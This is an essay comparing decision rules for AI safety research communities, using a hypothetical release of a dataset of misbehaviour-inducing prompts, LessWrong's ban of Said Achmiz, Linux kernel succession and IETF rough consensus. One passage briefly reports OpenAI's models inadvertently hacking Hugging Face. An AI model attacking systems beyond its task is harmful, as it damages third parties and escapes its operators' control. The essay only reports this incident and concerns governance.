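# Who should decide in AI safety research communities: consensus, elections or a single head

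## The decisions AI safety researchers share, and the ways to make them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue something their makers did not intend. Researchers work for AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes. They disagree about a good deal, but they draw on the same few funders, read the same forums and sign joint public statements. The AI safety research community consists of these researchers and their organisations, funders and forums. It has no common legal body or constitution, and therefore no written rule for who makes the decisions that affect everyone in it.

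There are four main positions on who should have the final say: one accountable head, the whole community by open consensus, leaders whom the members elect, or nobody, with each organisation governing itself. Open source software projects, internet standards bodies and Wikipedia have faced the same choice for decades and left a long record. Much of the dispute is about group size. Consensus is attractive in a small group, but it is far from clear whether it still works in a large one, or what replaces it when it fails.

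### What the community has to decide

The biggest decisions are about money. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant there needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders and what each expects to give in 2026. The amounts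 add up to about $1.85 billion, a little over half of it from Coefficient Giving, though the total counts some money twice where one funder gives through another.

Forum administrators decide who may post. On the Alignment Forum, an online venue for alignment research that opened in 2018, only members can post without review. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the membership at 50 to 100 in 2021. Members can also promote other people's writing to the forum. The administrators are likely to offer membership only once several existing members are excited about a person's work, so doing alignment research for a living is not enough. Non-members submit writing for review or post on LessWrong, a more open site that the same team runs under one head administrator. A board with representatives from the major research organisations and some independent members oversees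 the forum's major decisions.

Employers mostly decide what researchers publish or withhold. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their staff, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) said it consulted closely with the US government "on what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Each company has a chief executive who can settle internal arguments. Researchers outside the two companies cannot take a disagreement to either chief executive, and they learn only what the companies choose to release.

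The field has no official spokesperson. In practice, the people who speak for it are those who draft a letter and collect signatures. A group of AI companies did this for a letter on cyber defence in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories predicted a growing number of increasingly complicated AI cyberattacks in the months ahead. The drafters needed only the signatories' consent to make this public forecast about AI risk.

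A single organisation can also start a standard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, has announced a $5–20 million prize for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies, to look for security risks before a model goes into use. Whoever decides which inspections qualify will partly define what a proper inspection is.

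Governments also hold some of these powers. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, Manifund lists AI Forge, a programme of two federal research agencies that works with the government's AI standards centre. It offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

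### Twelve researchers and a dataset

Suppose twelve researchers have built a dataset of prompts that make AI models misbehave, and must decide whether to release it. Seven want to, three don't mind either way, and two are against. One of the two objects because some of the prompts still work on models in public use, the other because developers could train on the data and so ruin it as a test. Each row of the table applies a different decision rule to these same views.

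| Rule | How it works | What happens to the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | One person decides and needs nobody's agreement | Whatever the head prefers, even if the head is one of the two |
| Unanimity | Everyone who votes must vote yes | No release |
| Consensus | A proposal passes only when the group has dealt with the objections, whatever the head count | No release until the group has dealt with both objections |
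| Rough consensus | The group must answer every objection but need not accept it; a consensus caller rules on whether it has | Release is possible over the two, if the caller finds both objections answered |
| Lazy consensus | Silence counts as agreement: a proposal passes if nobody objects within a set time | No release if either opponent speaks up in time |
| Majority vote | More votes for than against | Release, by seven to two |
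| Elected council | Members vote in a small body for a fixed term, and it has the final say between elections | Probably release |
| Sortition | A lottery among the members picks the people who decide | Release on about 73 per cent of draws |

If the group requires a two-thirds majority, the result depends on whether that means two-thirds of votes cast or of all members. Seven of nine votes cast is enough, but seven of twelve members is one short, in which case the three people who do not care decide the outcome by not voting. DataLad's *Decision making process*, the rulebook of an open source tool for managing research data, mentions both members and votes cast in its threshold for decisions as large as replacing the codebase. Its unanimity rule counts only votes cast, so the three would not affect the result by not voting, but the two opponents would still block the release.

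The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open source projects, uses a consensus rule for some decisions and a majority rule for others. A change to code needs three votes in favour, and a single vote against is a veto that nobody can override. A veto counts only if the objector gives a technical justification. The two opponents have their reasons, so the dataset would stay unpublished until they withdrew their vetoes. Releasing a finished package requires at least three votes in favour and more for than against, and nobody has a veto. The twelve would therefore have to decide whether publishing a dataset is more like changing code or releasing a package, and whoever made that choice would determine the outcome. Apache's guidance is not quite consistent on releases, because *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* uses declaring a release as its example of a vote that any committee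 member can block.

Apache voters can also shade their votes. A +0 means roughly "fine by me", and a −0.9 means that the voter really dislikes the idea but will not stand in the way. An opponent of the dataset who chose −0.9 over −1 would have put strong disapproval on the record and let the proposal through. (For code changes the foundation recommends whole numbers, since the voter either approves or does not.)

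Rough consensus comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can take part in the IETF and nobody is a member, so it has no known set of people entitled to vote, as Resnick (2014) pointed out in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. Instead, the chair of a working group acts as consensus caller and weighs objections without counting them. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a draft that the IETF has not adopted, distinguishes between accommodating an objection and addressing it. A group accommodates an objection by changing the proposal to satisfy it. Addressing an objection takes less. The group has to hear and understand it, and it then stops blocking the decision if the objector drops it, or if the caller finds either that it does not bear on the merits or that it is a real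 problem outweighed by the weaknesses of the alternatives.

The group could accommodate one objection by removing the prompts that still work from the dataset, but the caller would then have to check that people still want to release the rest. The worry about training is harder to address, because any public release carries that risk. If nobody replies to it, the group has no rough consensus, even with seven supporters. If the group has discussed it thoroughly, the caller may find that keeping the dataset private is worse, for example because outsiders could not check results based on it. The caller can then declare rough consensus even though the objection is sound and its author still holds it, but has to explain the reasoning and name the alternatives. Nottingham and Resnick acknowledge that other standards bodies would find no consensus in this case. The definition those bodies share,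 which comes from the international organisations ISO and IEC, requires that there be no sustained opposition on substantial issues.

The draft advises callers not to rule on documents they wrote themselves, which can be hard for small groups to follow. All twelve researchers built the dataset, so they would need an outside caller.

Lazy consensus suits decisions that nobody expects to be contentious. At Apache, a programmer might announce that she will commit a patch in three days unless someone objects. The foundation generally advises keeping votes open for at least 72 hours so that people in every time zone can take part. If the group decided about the dataset this way, the result would depend on whether the two opponents read their mail that week, and the three indifferent members would count as consenting. Nottingham and Resnick count silence as assent only if nobody has contested the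 proposal and people have had notice and time to respond. An objection stands even if the objector doesn't repeat it, so the seven could not get the proposal through by waiting until the other two were away.

If the twelve elect a council of three, and each person casts three votes, the seven who favor release can fill every seat by voting together. The council then releases the dataset, with no member opposed. Real councils are less predictable because people seldom elect one to decide about a single dataset. They might choose three colleagues who run meetings well and find out afterwards what they think about publication.

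A lottery for the same three seats could produce 220 different panels. If nobody changes their mind and the indifferent abstain, supporters outnumber opponents on 161 panels, opponents outnumber supporters on 16, and the other 43 tie. Neither opponent has a seat on 120 of the panels, so more often than not the panel would weigh the objections without either person who raised them.

### Deciding, removing and hearing

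Rules like these differ in who decides, who can remove the decider, and whom the decider has to hear. People tend to combine these three questions into a single scale from authoritarian to democratic. A structure is authoritarian, in the purely descriptive sense, if a person or body decides without needing the members' agreement and the members cannot vote it out. Such a decider may still be required to hear objections. A head who has to answer every objection before ruling gives the two opponents of the dataset more of a hearing than a majority vote does, since under a majority vote the seven don't have to reply to them. The IETF's chairs are in roughly that position. A chair makes the decision and is not bound by the numbers on either side, but she cannot ignore an objection, and any participant can appeal. Members can remove an elected council at the next election, but the election alone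 does not oblige the councillors to listen to anyone before then.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran into trouble in 2026 by blurring two of these questions. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that organises its grants, asked nine outside organisations to review 30–35 proposed grants and give a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on each. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the panel has no decision-making power. But early messages to the people recommending grants had described it as able to approve or veto them, and the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. Manifund quotes him as writing that the year's grant process as a whole "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators". Five of the nine organisations have not agreed to let the company name them, so applicants cannot get a full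 list of the organisations it consulted.

Any decision rule a community like this adopts binds its members only loosely. A company can order its staff to publish or keep quiet, but the community can't give orders because people take part voluntarily and are paid by employers who answer to someone else. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation over the researcher's public statements. That ended its own support, but SFF couldn't stop him from working, publishing or seeking money elsewhere. Forum administrators can likewise reject a post but can't stop the writer from publishing it elsewhere. The community has to rely on persuasion, and members who remain unpersuaded can leave instead of trying to change it from within. Leaving can be difficult because funding options are limited. Only six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table take general applications, and those six expect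 to give about $142 million between them in 2026, less than a tenth of the total, though Coefficient Giving also runs open calls on set subjects.

The twelve researchers have the same difficulty on a small scale. Each has a copy of the dataset, so any one of them can reverse a decision to withhold it by uploading their copy.

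## The case for one person with the final say

On LessWrong, the most active forum for discussing AI alignment, the power to ban people belongs to the head administrator, Oliver Habryka. In August 2025 he banned Said Achmiz, one of the site's best-known commenters, for three years. In the announcement, *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he described the forum's moderation standard as "unilateral dictatorship awarded to a head admin" and explained why he preferred that to handing the case to judges.

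Habryka, chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is a steward, meaning a person who holds the final say over a shared project and claims to use it on the community's behalf. About seven years before the ban, LessWrong's users voted on whether to turn the old site into an archive or move to a new version with him in charge. Users have no vote on whether he stays, so the structure is authoritarian in the descriptive sense, even though it began with a vote.

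### Seven years with one commenter

Achmiz built GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong, and a separate site that hosts the forum's founding essays. Habryka thinks few people did as much to shape LessWrong's culture. Some users told Habryka that the forum was valuable because it forced authors to get their arguments in order, while others said that posting there was unrewarding because commenters would sneer and tear into some minor point. When he asked how people had formed either impression, they often mentioned a comment by Achmiz.

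Habryka objected mainly to a pattern in Achmiz's comments. As he describes it, Achmiz would ask an innocent-looking question, dismiss the author's answer as inadequate, and suggest that the failure to answer properly reflected badly on the author. When asked what he was implying, Achmiz would say he was only discussing the subject. Habryka guesses that a critical comment takes about five times as long to answer well as to write, so one persistent critic can wear out almost any author.

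The first warning came about eight years before the ban. A moderator told Achmiz, roughly, to change or leave, and he replied that he would rather not take part than change. He carried on as before and nobody banned him. Another warning came a year or so later, in a thread of about 32,000 words. Habryka then spent a New Year's Eve and New Year's Day writing some 40 comments in an argument that reached 35,000 words. In 2023, a conflict between Achmiz and another prominent author, Duncan Sabien, led to a moderation post with 560 comments, or 64,000 words, and a three-month limit of three comments per post per week for Achmiz. The last thread, a month before the ban, ran to 61,000 words. It began after an author barred Achmiz from commenting on his posts and Achmiz and others called the author a coward.

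Those four threads total about 192,000 words. Habryka estimated his own time at around a hundred hours almost every year, and he spent more than 60 hours writing the announcement.

Habryka could have banned Achmiz at any point, but held off because he valued the websites and some of the criticism. Having one person in charge did not make the decision quick, but it meant that someone could end the argument. The moderators and Achmiz never agreed on how people should behave on the forum, so if a ban had needed everyone's agreement, the dispute could have gone on until one side lost patience.

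### Why Habryka did not want judges

Habryka considered two ways of handling a case this serious. He could appoint impartial judges and give them tenure and substantial independent power, or he could decide himself and take personal responsibility, as a chief executive does when firing someone. He thought about appointing judges for quite a while, but decided against it and gave three reasons.

A good judge must have thought for a long time about moderation, incentives and the design of institutions, and people like that are expensive to hire. Habryka also doubted that judges would try hard enough. On the committees and panels he has seen, "everyone on them half-asses their job", because the members rarely have a stake in the result, whereas his own salary and reputation depend on how LessWrong does. He thinks institutions favor committees largely because a committee's decision is harder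 to attack from outside. He would rather an unhappy user could talk to the person responsible, who might change his mind during the conversation.

The point about motivation also supports the case against a single head. A man whose salary depends on the forum has good reason to think carefully about a ban, but he also has reason to conclude that a critic who exhausts him is bad for the forum. A judge with no stake might be lazy, but would have less to gain from either verdict. Habryka's view of committees also rests on what he has seen of them, since he did not try one on this case.

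A commenter under the announcement added that some behaviour burdens everybody but is very hard to prove to an outsider, so a bad actor can easily exploit a forum that acts only on clear proof. Someone therefore has to be able to decide without a perfect justification.

Habryka also argues for heavier penalties where proof is difficult. If a person gains *g* from breaking a rule, and moderators catch it with probability *p*, the penalty has to exceed *g*/*p* to deter them. If moderators catch one violation in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Another commenter objected that the formula leaves out innocent people, and that offences which are hard to prove probably produce more mistaken verdicts. Habryka accepted this. Mistaken verdicts are a particular worry under a single head, who can impose the heavier penalty without convincing anyone else.

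In May 2026 Zack Davis, a longtime LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, published an 18,000-word reply, *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. Anna Salamon, who has run the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to the forum, was among those who answered him. She thought Achmiz should have stayed but defended Habryka's authority to ban him. She argued that many tasks go better when one person or team is in charge of them for a good while and acts on its own best guess, without other people managing every step. She thought that running LessWrong was such a task and that any likely replacement for Habryka would do it worse.

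Salamon's argument is harder to answer than Habryka's own because it does not depend on Habryka having been right about Achmiz. Davis replied that it works for choosing a database design or decorating a hotel, where nobody has much reason to suspect the decision-maker's motives. Expelling a longstanding critic from a public forum is different, he argued, because it is easy to see how a person might misuse that power. Salamon and Davis therefore disagree mainly about which decisions a single head should make.

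### What limits him

Habryka wanted some of the benefits of a court without appointing one. His announcement offers six limits on his own power:

- If colleagues at Lightcone disagree with a decision, he will encourage them to publish their reasons.
- Before banning anyone with a substantial history of comments, he will nearly always take at least a few days away from the discussion.
- Past decisions serve as case law, which users can look up on a moderation page. From this case he drew the rule that commenters are partly responsible for the subtext that many readers find in their comments, and another against winning arguments by attrition.
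- The person he rules against can almost always reply on the site. Achmiz had ten days to send a statement of about 3,000 words, and two weeks to answer people in a thread set aside for it.
- Anyone who disagrees can leave. He asks them to do it loudly, so that other people know.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, could give the head moderator's job to someone else, or Lightcone's board could replace Habryka as chief executive.

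There is no further appeal. Habryka applies the first four limits himself, deciding when he has cooled off and which precedent fits. Only dismissal is up to other people, and he admits the process for it is "not as clear to me as I would like". One member of Lightcone's board, who writes as Vaniver, had taken part in the moderators' discussions of Achmiz for years and was "sad but weakly supportive" of the ban. An appeal to the board would therefore have gone partly to someone who had already formed a view.

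Vaniver had suggested giving users a say through a vote modeled on ostracism in ancient Athens. Citizens there first voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If they chose to, each could write down a name, and a person with enough votes against him was exiled for ten years. On LessWrong, this would have shown whether most users wanted Achmiz gone, which moderators could not claim to know from complaints. But Vaniver also noted that voters would know less about the case than the moderators did, and that nobody would first talk to the offender about changing. A thousand people considering who annoyed them most could also easily spend more time in total than the moderators had. Habryka told a critic that "LessWrong is not a democracy" and that he would have made the same decision if all the complaints had disappeared.

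Users had been promised that they could object in public. A user called Sting then posted a question about which top authors Achmiz had driven away. According to Davis, the post had 48 points from 19 votes when Habryka took it off the forum's listings and turned it into a comment under his own announcement. Habryka said that merging threads was fairly routine, and that a string of new posts would take him another hundred hours. Davis went through 80 unlisted posts and found no other case like it. He added that other people could discuss the ban without Habryka having to answer. Habryka does allow prominent dissent, since Davis's own much longer attack appeared as a full post, but he also decides when users have discussed one of his decisions enough.

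### The judge as a party to the dispute

Habryka had been arguing with Achmiz for years before he ruled on him. When Achmiz asked in June 2025 which authors he was supposed to have discouraged, Habryka included himself, which made him a complainant as well as the judge. He was also a witness, since he later wrote that he had seen enough of Achmiz's comments first-hand to decide without anyone else's complaints.

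Achmiz used his two weeks to argue, in the comments on the announcement, that people in authority should meet a higher standard of evidence than others because they often have more to gain from misleading people. He also complained that moderators were downvoting his replies during the dispute. Habryka confirmed that he had downvoted one because he thought it was a bad comment.

An outside judge might have been useful for weighing the evidence about discouraged authors. Habryka had written that many top authors named Achmiz as a top reason for not posting. His June list also included the writers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Davis asked Alexander, who said that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. When shown this reply, Habryka recalled a conversation from around 2019, and Alexander later told Davis, "I don't remember and basically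 trust Oli." Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz changed from bad to good once he understood that the bluntness was deliberate. Habryka remembered discussing this with Falkovich and thought his case was more complicated.

Several other authors did complain publicly. Sabien had held back a post because of Achmiz, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand thought it would be good if Achmiz left. Two more described him as one of the worst parts of using the site, but neither wanted him banned from it. One opposed site-wide bans for causing discomfort, and the other thought it was enough for authors to bar him from their own posts. Habryka also counted about ten private complaints from active users, and said that almost nobody else had drawn nearly as many. The record shows that Achmiz was unusually unpopular with authors, but it is much weaker evidence that he kept many of the best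 ones away. Nobody was responsible for checking that claim before Habryka published it, and Davis checked it afterwards in his own time.

Habryka replied that the complaints had not decided the matter, and that most of the announcement explained what he thought had gone wrong in the conversations themselves. Davis answered that if Achmiz's comments threatened the site, prominent authors should have been complaining about them, so it mattered whether they had complained.

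Alicorn, who had used LessWrong for sixteen years, said the moderators could have banned Achmiz and told people why if none of them could face dealing with him any longer. Alicorn would have respected that. Instead, Habryka had tried to show that he was objectively right about what Achmiz was doing, and Alicorn didn't see that behavior in the comments he cited. Habryka answered that the forum was less his "personal fiefdom" than most, because he had inherited it and had to earn the right to run it. He thought "something closer to courts" and checks and balances was appropriate for a place that mattered this much to AI alignment.

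Davis thinks Habryka is mixing up two kinds of authority. The owner of a website may run it as he likes and exclude anyone. A steward looks after an institution on behalf of a community, and Achmiz, who joined years before Habryka, belongs to that community. Habryka claims the authority of a steward, so he needs a better reason to exclude Achmiz than being tired of him.

### Leaving, and what else he could have done

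Habryka says he is comfortable with so few checks mainly because people are free to leave. He argues that there are many other places on the internet to read and discuss ideas, and that giving up LessWrong is probably not a big loss. One user, sunwillrise, announced that they were leaving permanently in protest, and several people, including supporters of the ban, asked them to stay. A member of the site's team then pointed out that sunwillrise had deactivated their account twelve times before and always come back, which suggests that even a public departure can be a weak signal to the person in charge.

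Leaving is also harder than Habryka suggests. Davis quotes Habryka's 2017 plans for the new LessWrong, which drew on an essay by Salamon about the need for a single place of conversation. Habryka wanted to bring back people who had scattered across many blogs, so that everyone could assume the others had read the same things. The better this worked, the more people lost by leaving. Davis stayed. He compares LessWrong to Twitter, which he uses because everyone else does, and advises writers to keep their own blogs and post links on the forum.

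He also argues that Habryka had a milder remedy. Since 2018, authors with enough karma, the points users earn from votes, have been able to bar individuals from commenting on their posts. They need 50 points for personal posts and 2,000 for front-page posts. Eight authors had barred Achmiz. Others who disliked his comments could have done the same, and everyone else could have kept reading him.

Habryka answers that barring Achmiz made trouble for authors socially, because he would say elsewhere on the site that they were acting in bad faith. The moderators had already told him to stop doing this and limited his commenting over it. Davis regards most of these remarks as fair comment by someone who could no longer reply in the original thread. As a compromise, Salamon suggested that the moderators could have barred Achmiz from everybody's posts by default and let any author who wanted his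 criticism readmit him, so that authors could still choose without having to confront him.

### One merge, over a hundred maintainers

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers and on Android phones. It is a much bigger project than LessWrong and has had a single head for far longer. According to its documentation, over 100 maintainers each handle changes in their own repository, a stored copy of the code with its history. One person, normally Linux's founder Linus Torvalds, then pulls their work into the mainline repository, which holds the official version.

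A single head has a clearer job in a software project than on a forum. Two Linux maintainers can make changes that each work alone but break each other when combined, and somebody has to choose between them because there is only one official kernel. If Linus Torvalds refuses a change, the people who wrote it can still keep it in their own repository, whereas a person banned from LessWrong loses access to the whole discussion.

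In January 2026 kernel developers proposed a written procedure for replacing him. Williams and Corbet (2026), in *Documentation*, called it "a plan for a plan" and named the file "conclave", after the meeting at which cardinals elect a pope. It followed a discussion at the Maintainers Summit, a meeting for invited kernel developers, and three other developers reviewed the text. It works as follows:

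1. The procedure starts if whoever maintains the mainline repository becomes unwilling or unable to go on, and cannot arrange the handover either.
2. Within 72 hours, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit opens a discussion with the people invited to that summit. The backup for this job is the chair of the Technical Advisory Board at the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports the kernel.
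3. These invitees and the board meet as soon as possible, online or in person, in whatever way lets the most people take part. If there has been no summit for 15 months, the board chooses the invitees. They can bring in other maintainers.
4. The organiser chairs the meeting, which considers how to run the repository for the long-term health of the project and its community.
5. Within two weeks, a representative announces the next steps on a mailing list. The Linux Foundation helps to carry them out, with guidance from the board.

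The plan names no successor and gives no voting rule. The people at the meeting may choose one replacement or several, and they don't have to choose anyone within the two weeks, because the deadline is only for announcing what happens next. Most of the people deciding happened to be invited to the previous summit, and other contributors hear about the decision afterwards.

Even a project with a strong head relies on agreement within a group when the head leaves. If the developers settle in advance who will call a meeting about the succession and who will attend, they avoid arguing about this during an emergency. The founder of the programming language Python stepped down in 2018 without naming a successor, and its developers had to work out a new system of government afterwards.

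The Linux kernel's succession plan applies if Torvalds cannot or will not continue, but not if he stays and does the job badly. At LessWrong, Habryka can name the people who might dismiss him, but not the procedure they would follow. Kernel developers who lost confidence in Torvalds could still fork the code, copying it and carrying on under someone else. LessWrong's users would find it much harder to take their readers with them.

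### How much the head contributes

In 2018, other people did the final work on version 4.19 of Linux in place of Torvalds, which is the closest thing to an experiment on how much the project depends on him. The Linux kernel project cites this as proof that he can be replaced when necessary. It is good evidence that others can handle the routine part of his job. But one release is too short a test to show whether maintainers would accept a substitute's ruling in a bitter dispute, or what would happen over several years without him.

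Delegation probably explains more of the project's size. If Torvalds had to examine every change from scratch, the kernel could grow only as fast as he could read. Because maintainers check the work first, he can concentrate on combining it and on disputes they cannot settle. To tell how much the maintainers decide without him, one would need to know how often he rejects what they send and how often they hold something back because they expect him to reject it. The number of maintainers alone does not show this.

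LessWrong has less room for this. Twenty commenters as difficult as Achmiz, at a hundred hours a year each, would take up about 2,000 hours, or a full working year. One reason Habryka gives for letting authors moderate their own posts is that his team cannot do all the moderating. Another, which is in tension with the ban, is that a mistake by the site's moderators can shut a point of view out of the whole site, while an author's mistake affects only part of it.

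A single head is most useful where people have to produce one version of something, as kernel developers do. AI safety researchers sometimes have to as well, when they write a joint letter or set the rules of a forum. But in most of their work, two groups can pursue incompatible ideas for years without anyone having to merge them, and a head who chose between them early could stop the better one.

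## The case for open consensus

Internet standards, like the Linux kernel, need one official version, because computers that follow different rules cannot reliably exchange data. The IETF manages this without anyone in Torvalds's position. Its motto comes from a 1992 talk there by the computer scientist Dave Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favor of "rough consensus and running code". Running code is working software, which IETF participants are supposed to trust over a design that exists only on paper.

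The motto rests on the idea that a group should adopt a proposal once it has answered the objections. Neither rank nor numbers count, since a senior engineer can be wrong about a protocol and ninety people can all miss the same flaw. Resnick describes consensus as a tool for getting the best technical result, and says that voting leads people to game the system, ignore minority views and produce worse standards. He bases this on the IETF's experience and does not compare standards reached by consensus with those reached by voting.

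### Why the IETF hums

The IETF has more than 100 working groups, according to *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026), a draft revision of the official rules. Anyone can join one by signing up to its mailing list. If these groups voted, a company that wanted its own design in a standard could tell its staff to sign up the day before a vote. Recruits are much less useful under consensus, because an objection counts only once, however many people repeat it.

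If a group settles a divisive question by majority vote, Resnick expects people to take sides sooner the next time and dig in. He also warns against trades in which two engineers each drop a technical objection to the other's proposal, and the standard goes out with both faults. He doesn't count this as consensus. He also doesn't count it as consensus when a minority gives up because it is too tired to keep arguing, since the problem it raised is still there.

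A chair can make a group look more divided than it is by asking the wrong question. In one of his examples, a chair asks whether everyone is OK with data format A. Several people object, so she asks about format B, and even more object. She concludes that the group is deadlocked. She should have asked whether anyone could *not* live with format A, and why. People who merely preferred B would probably have kept quiet, and anyone who thought A unworkable would have explained the fault. If everyone can accept A, the group has full consensus, even if few of them like it best. If someone still holds an objection that the group has answered, the consensus is only rough. A proposal that nobody opposes because nobody cares has neither kind of consensus.

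A chair who wants to gauge opinion may ask people to hum for or against an option instead of raising their hands. A few loud hums for A and many half-hearted ones for B may mean that some people see a serious problem with B. The chair might then start by asking for objections to A, since B's lukewarm supporters may have none. The hum only helps her decide where to begin the discussion, and some evenly split groups have tossed a coin for the same purpose.

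A show of hands would give the chair much the same information as humming, but it might suggest that the count matters. Humming also has faults, because some people hum louder than others and the order of the questions can change the result. In 2014, Resnick complained that some chairs declared the louder hum the winner, which turned the hum into a vote.

### From charter to ruling

The IETF's current rules for working groups, which date from 1998, let the "dominant view" prevail. Under these rules, 51 per cent agreement is not rough consensus, while 99 per cent is better than rough. *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, July 2026) proposed a fuller procedure. The August revision is titled *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups*.

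The chair first checks that the group has authority to decide. The decision must fall within the tasks set out in the working group's charter. The group also can't overturn a position the whole IETF has settled, such as that protocol designers should treat mass surveillance as an attack. But it may decide that a general principle doesn't apply to its case, for example because its protocol will run only on networks where the usual advice about congestion is irrelevant. In the August version, Nottingham and Resnick urge caution about this because such assumptions have often turned out to be wrong.

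Next, the chair looks for substantial support, with no required percentage. Under the August version, this support should come from people who have engaged with the question, so that a proposal cannot pass just because few were paying attention. The chair may give weight to interest from people who would implement the proposal, and working software is better evidence than a promise to write it.

Members then raise objections. The chair can discard trivial or off-topic ones and answer a repeated one by pointing to the earlier reply. For any other objection, the objector has to explain the problem and the group has to consider it. If the group changes the proposal, the chair checks support again, since the new version may attract new objections.

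If an objection persists after all this, the chair rules on it. In the July version, she upholds an objection if it is coherent and bears on the merits and the group has not dealt with it. The group then has no rough consensus and must revise the proposal, find another answer or postpone the decision. She discounts an objection that does not bear on the merits, for instance because the person raising it cannot explain it or has no reply to the group's answer.

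These two categories didn't cover every objection. Suppose an objector correctly points out that a protocol will be slow on old hardware, and the group agrees but finds every alternative worse. The chair can't easily discount the objection, because it bears on the merits, or uphold it, because the group has considered it properly. In August Nottingham and Resnick replaced the two terms with a longer list.

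| What happens to the objection | July version | August version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group changes the proposal to satisfy it | Handled | Accommodated |
| The objector drops it | No separate category | Retracted |
| The chair finds that it does not bear on the merits | Discounted | Does not bear on the merits |
| It is sound, but the alternatives are worse | No clear category | Outweighed |
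| It is sound and the group has no adequate answer | Upheld | Stands |

To decide whether an objection is outweighed, the group works out whom each option would affect and how. It should prefer an option that gives everyone a usable result to one that is ideal for some people and severely harmful to others. It should also prefer the option with the weakest objections, even if another has wider support. The group can always leave out the disputed part or postpone the decision. Once it has reached and recorded rough consensus, it can reopen the question only if there is new information, not because a newcomer missed the discussion.

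The procedure is still a proposal by two people. Participants on an IETF mailing list discussed it in August and October (IETF, 2026). No working group had taken it up by the start of December, and the proposal will expire on 21 February 2027 unless it is renewed.

The IETF's official rewrite of the same rules partly conflicts with Resnick's reasoning. In slides for a November 2025 meeting, the editors called the line about 51 and 99 per cent confusing (IETF, 2025). The July 2026 version by Salz drops the line but still lets the dominant view prevail. Under that version, if 100 people at a meeting agree and a few people on the mailing list later disagree, chairs should allow time to consider the objections but treat the consensus as confirmed. On Resnick's reasoning, that would depend on whether the few had noticed something the hundred had missed. Even after three decades of rough consensus,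 the IETF has not fully settled how much numbers matter.

### A hundred recruits

Resnick uses two invented cases to distinguish consensus from counting votes. In the easier one, nearly all of the more than one hundred people working on a protocol want to go ahead. A few object that the protocol will congest the network because it can't slow down when traffic is heavy. Nobody replies, and a hundred people then write in to say that the document is ready. The group does not have even rough consensus, because the objection is still unanswered, and this would be true even if the people who raised it lost interest and left.

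In the other case, five people are in favour and a hundred are against. Half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group, and they have written a protocol that uses a well-known algorithm. One of them wants to replace it with a more elegant algorithm he has invented, which runs especially well on his own hardware. The other five reply that the existing algorithm is widely used and works acceptably even on his hardware, whereas a new one always carries some risk. The chair finds that they have answered the inventor's argument. The inventor is still unhappy, so he recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from his company who have never taken part before, and each of them posts a message asking for the new algorithm.

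The chair writes back to everyone who wrote in, including some people who work in sales, to explain what the group decided and ask whether they know of anything that would change the decision. Nobody replies, because they thought they were voting.

Under the 2026 procedure, the chair would reason roughly as follows. The choice of algorithm is within the group's charter. The five experts who engaged with the question support the protocol, while the hundred recruits have not engaged with the question. The objection that the group passed over a more elegant algorithm counts once, however many people repeat it. The group accepted that the algorithm was elegant but decided that the risk of adopting it mattered more, so the objection is outweighed. The chair can therefore declare rough consensus with five people for the protocol and a hundred and one against, as long as she gives this reasoning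 and names the new algorithm as the alternative.

The result would have been different if even one recruit from sales had shown that the existing algorithm failed on a common type of device, because the chair would then have had a new objection that nobody had answered.

Resnick thinks the same principle holds if the hundred are experienced engineers, although the chair's decision then becomes much harder. This is less convincing, because if a hundred engineers have read the group's answer and still think it is wrong, there is a fair chance that it is, whereas a hundred people from sales repeating a slogan give the chair no reason to doubt it. Companies also adopt internet standards voluntarily, so a chair who overruled most of the likely users might end up with a standard that nobody used. Resnick concedes that an appeal in such a case would be extremely hard to resolve, and that a group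 this dysfunctional could put the whole idea of rough consensus at risk. His case is a good argument for ignoring people recruited to repeat a position, but it gives a chair little help when many informed people disagree.

### Silence and vetoes at Apache

Quaker meetings decide by consensus. A moderator asks whether the group agrees, and silence means yes. The Apache Software Foundation found this impractical for its open source projects, which make decisions on mailing lists, where silence may only mean that people are busy. Its projects therefore hold explicit votes on important decisions that are hard to reverse. For routine decisions, many use lazy consensus, in which a proposal goes ahead unless someone objects. In some projects, a programmer makes the change first and removes it if someone complains.

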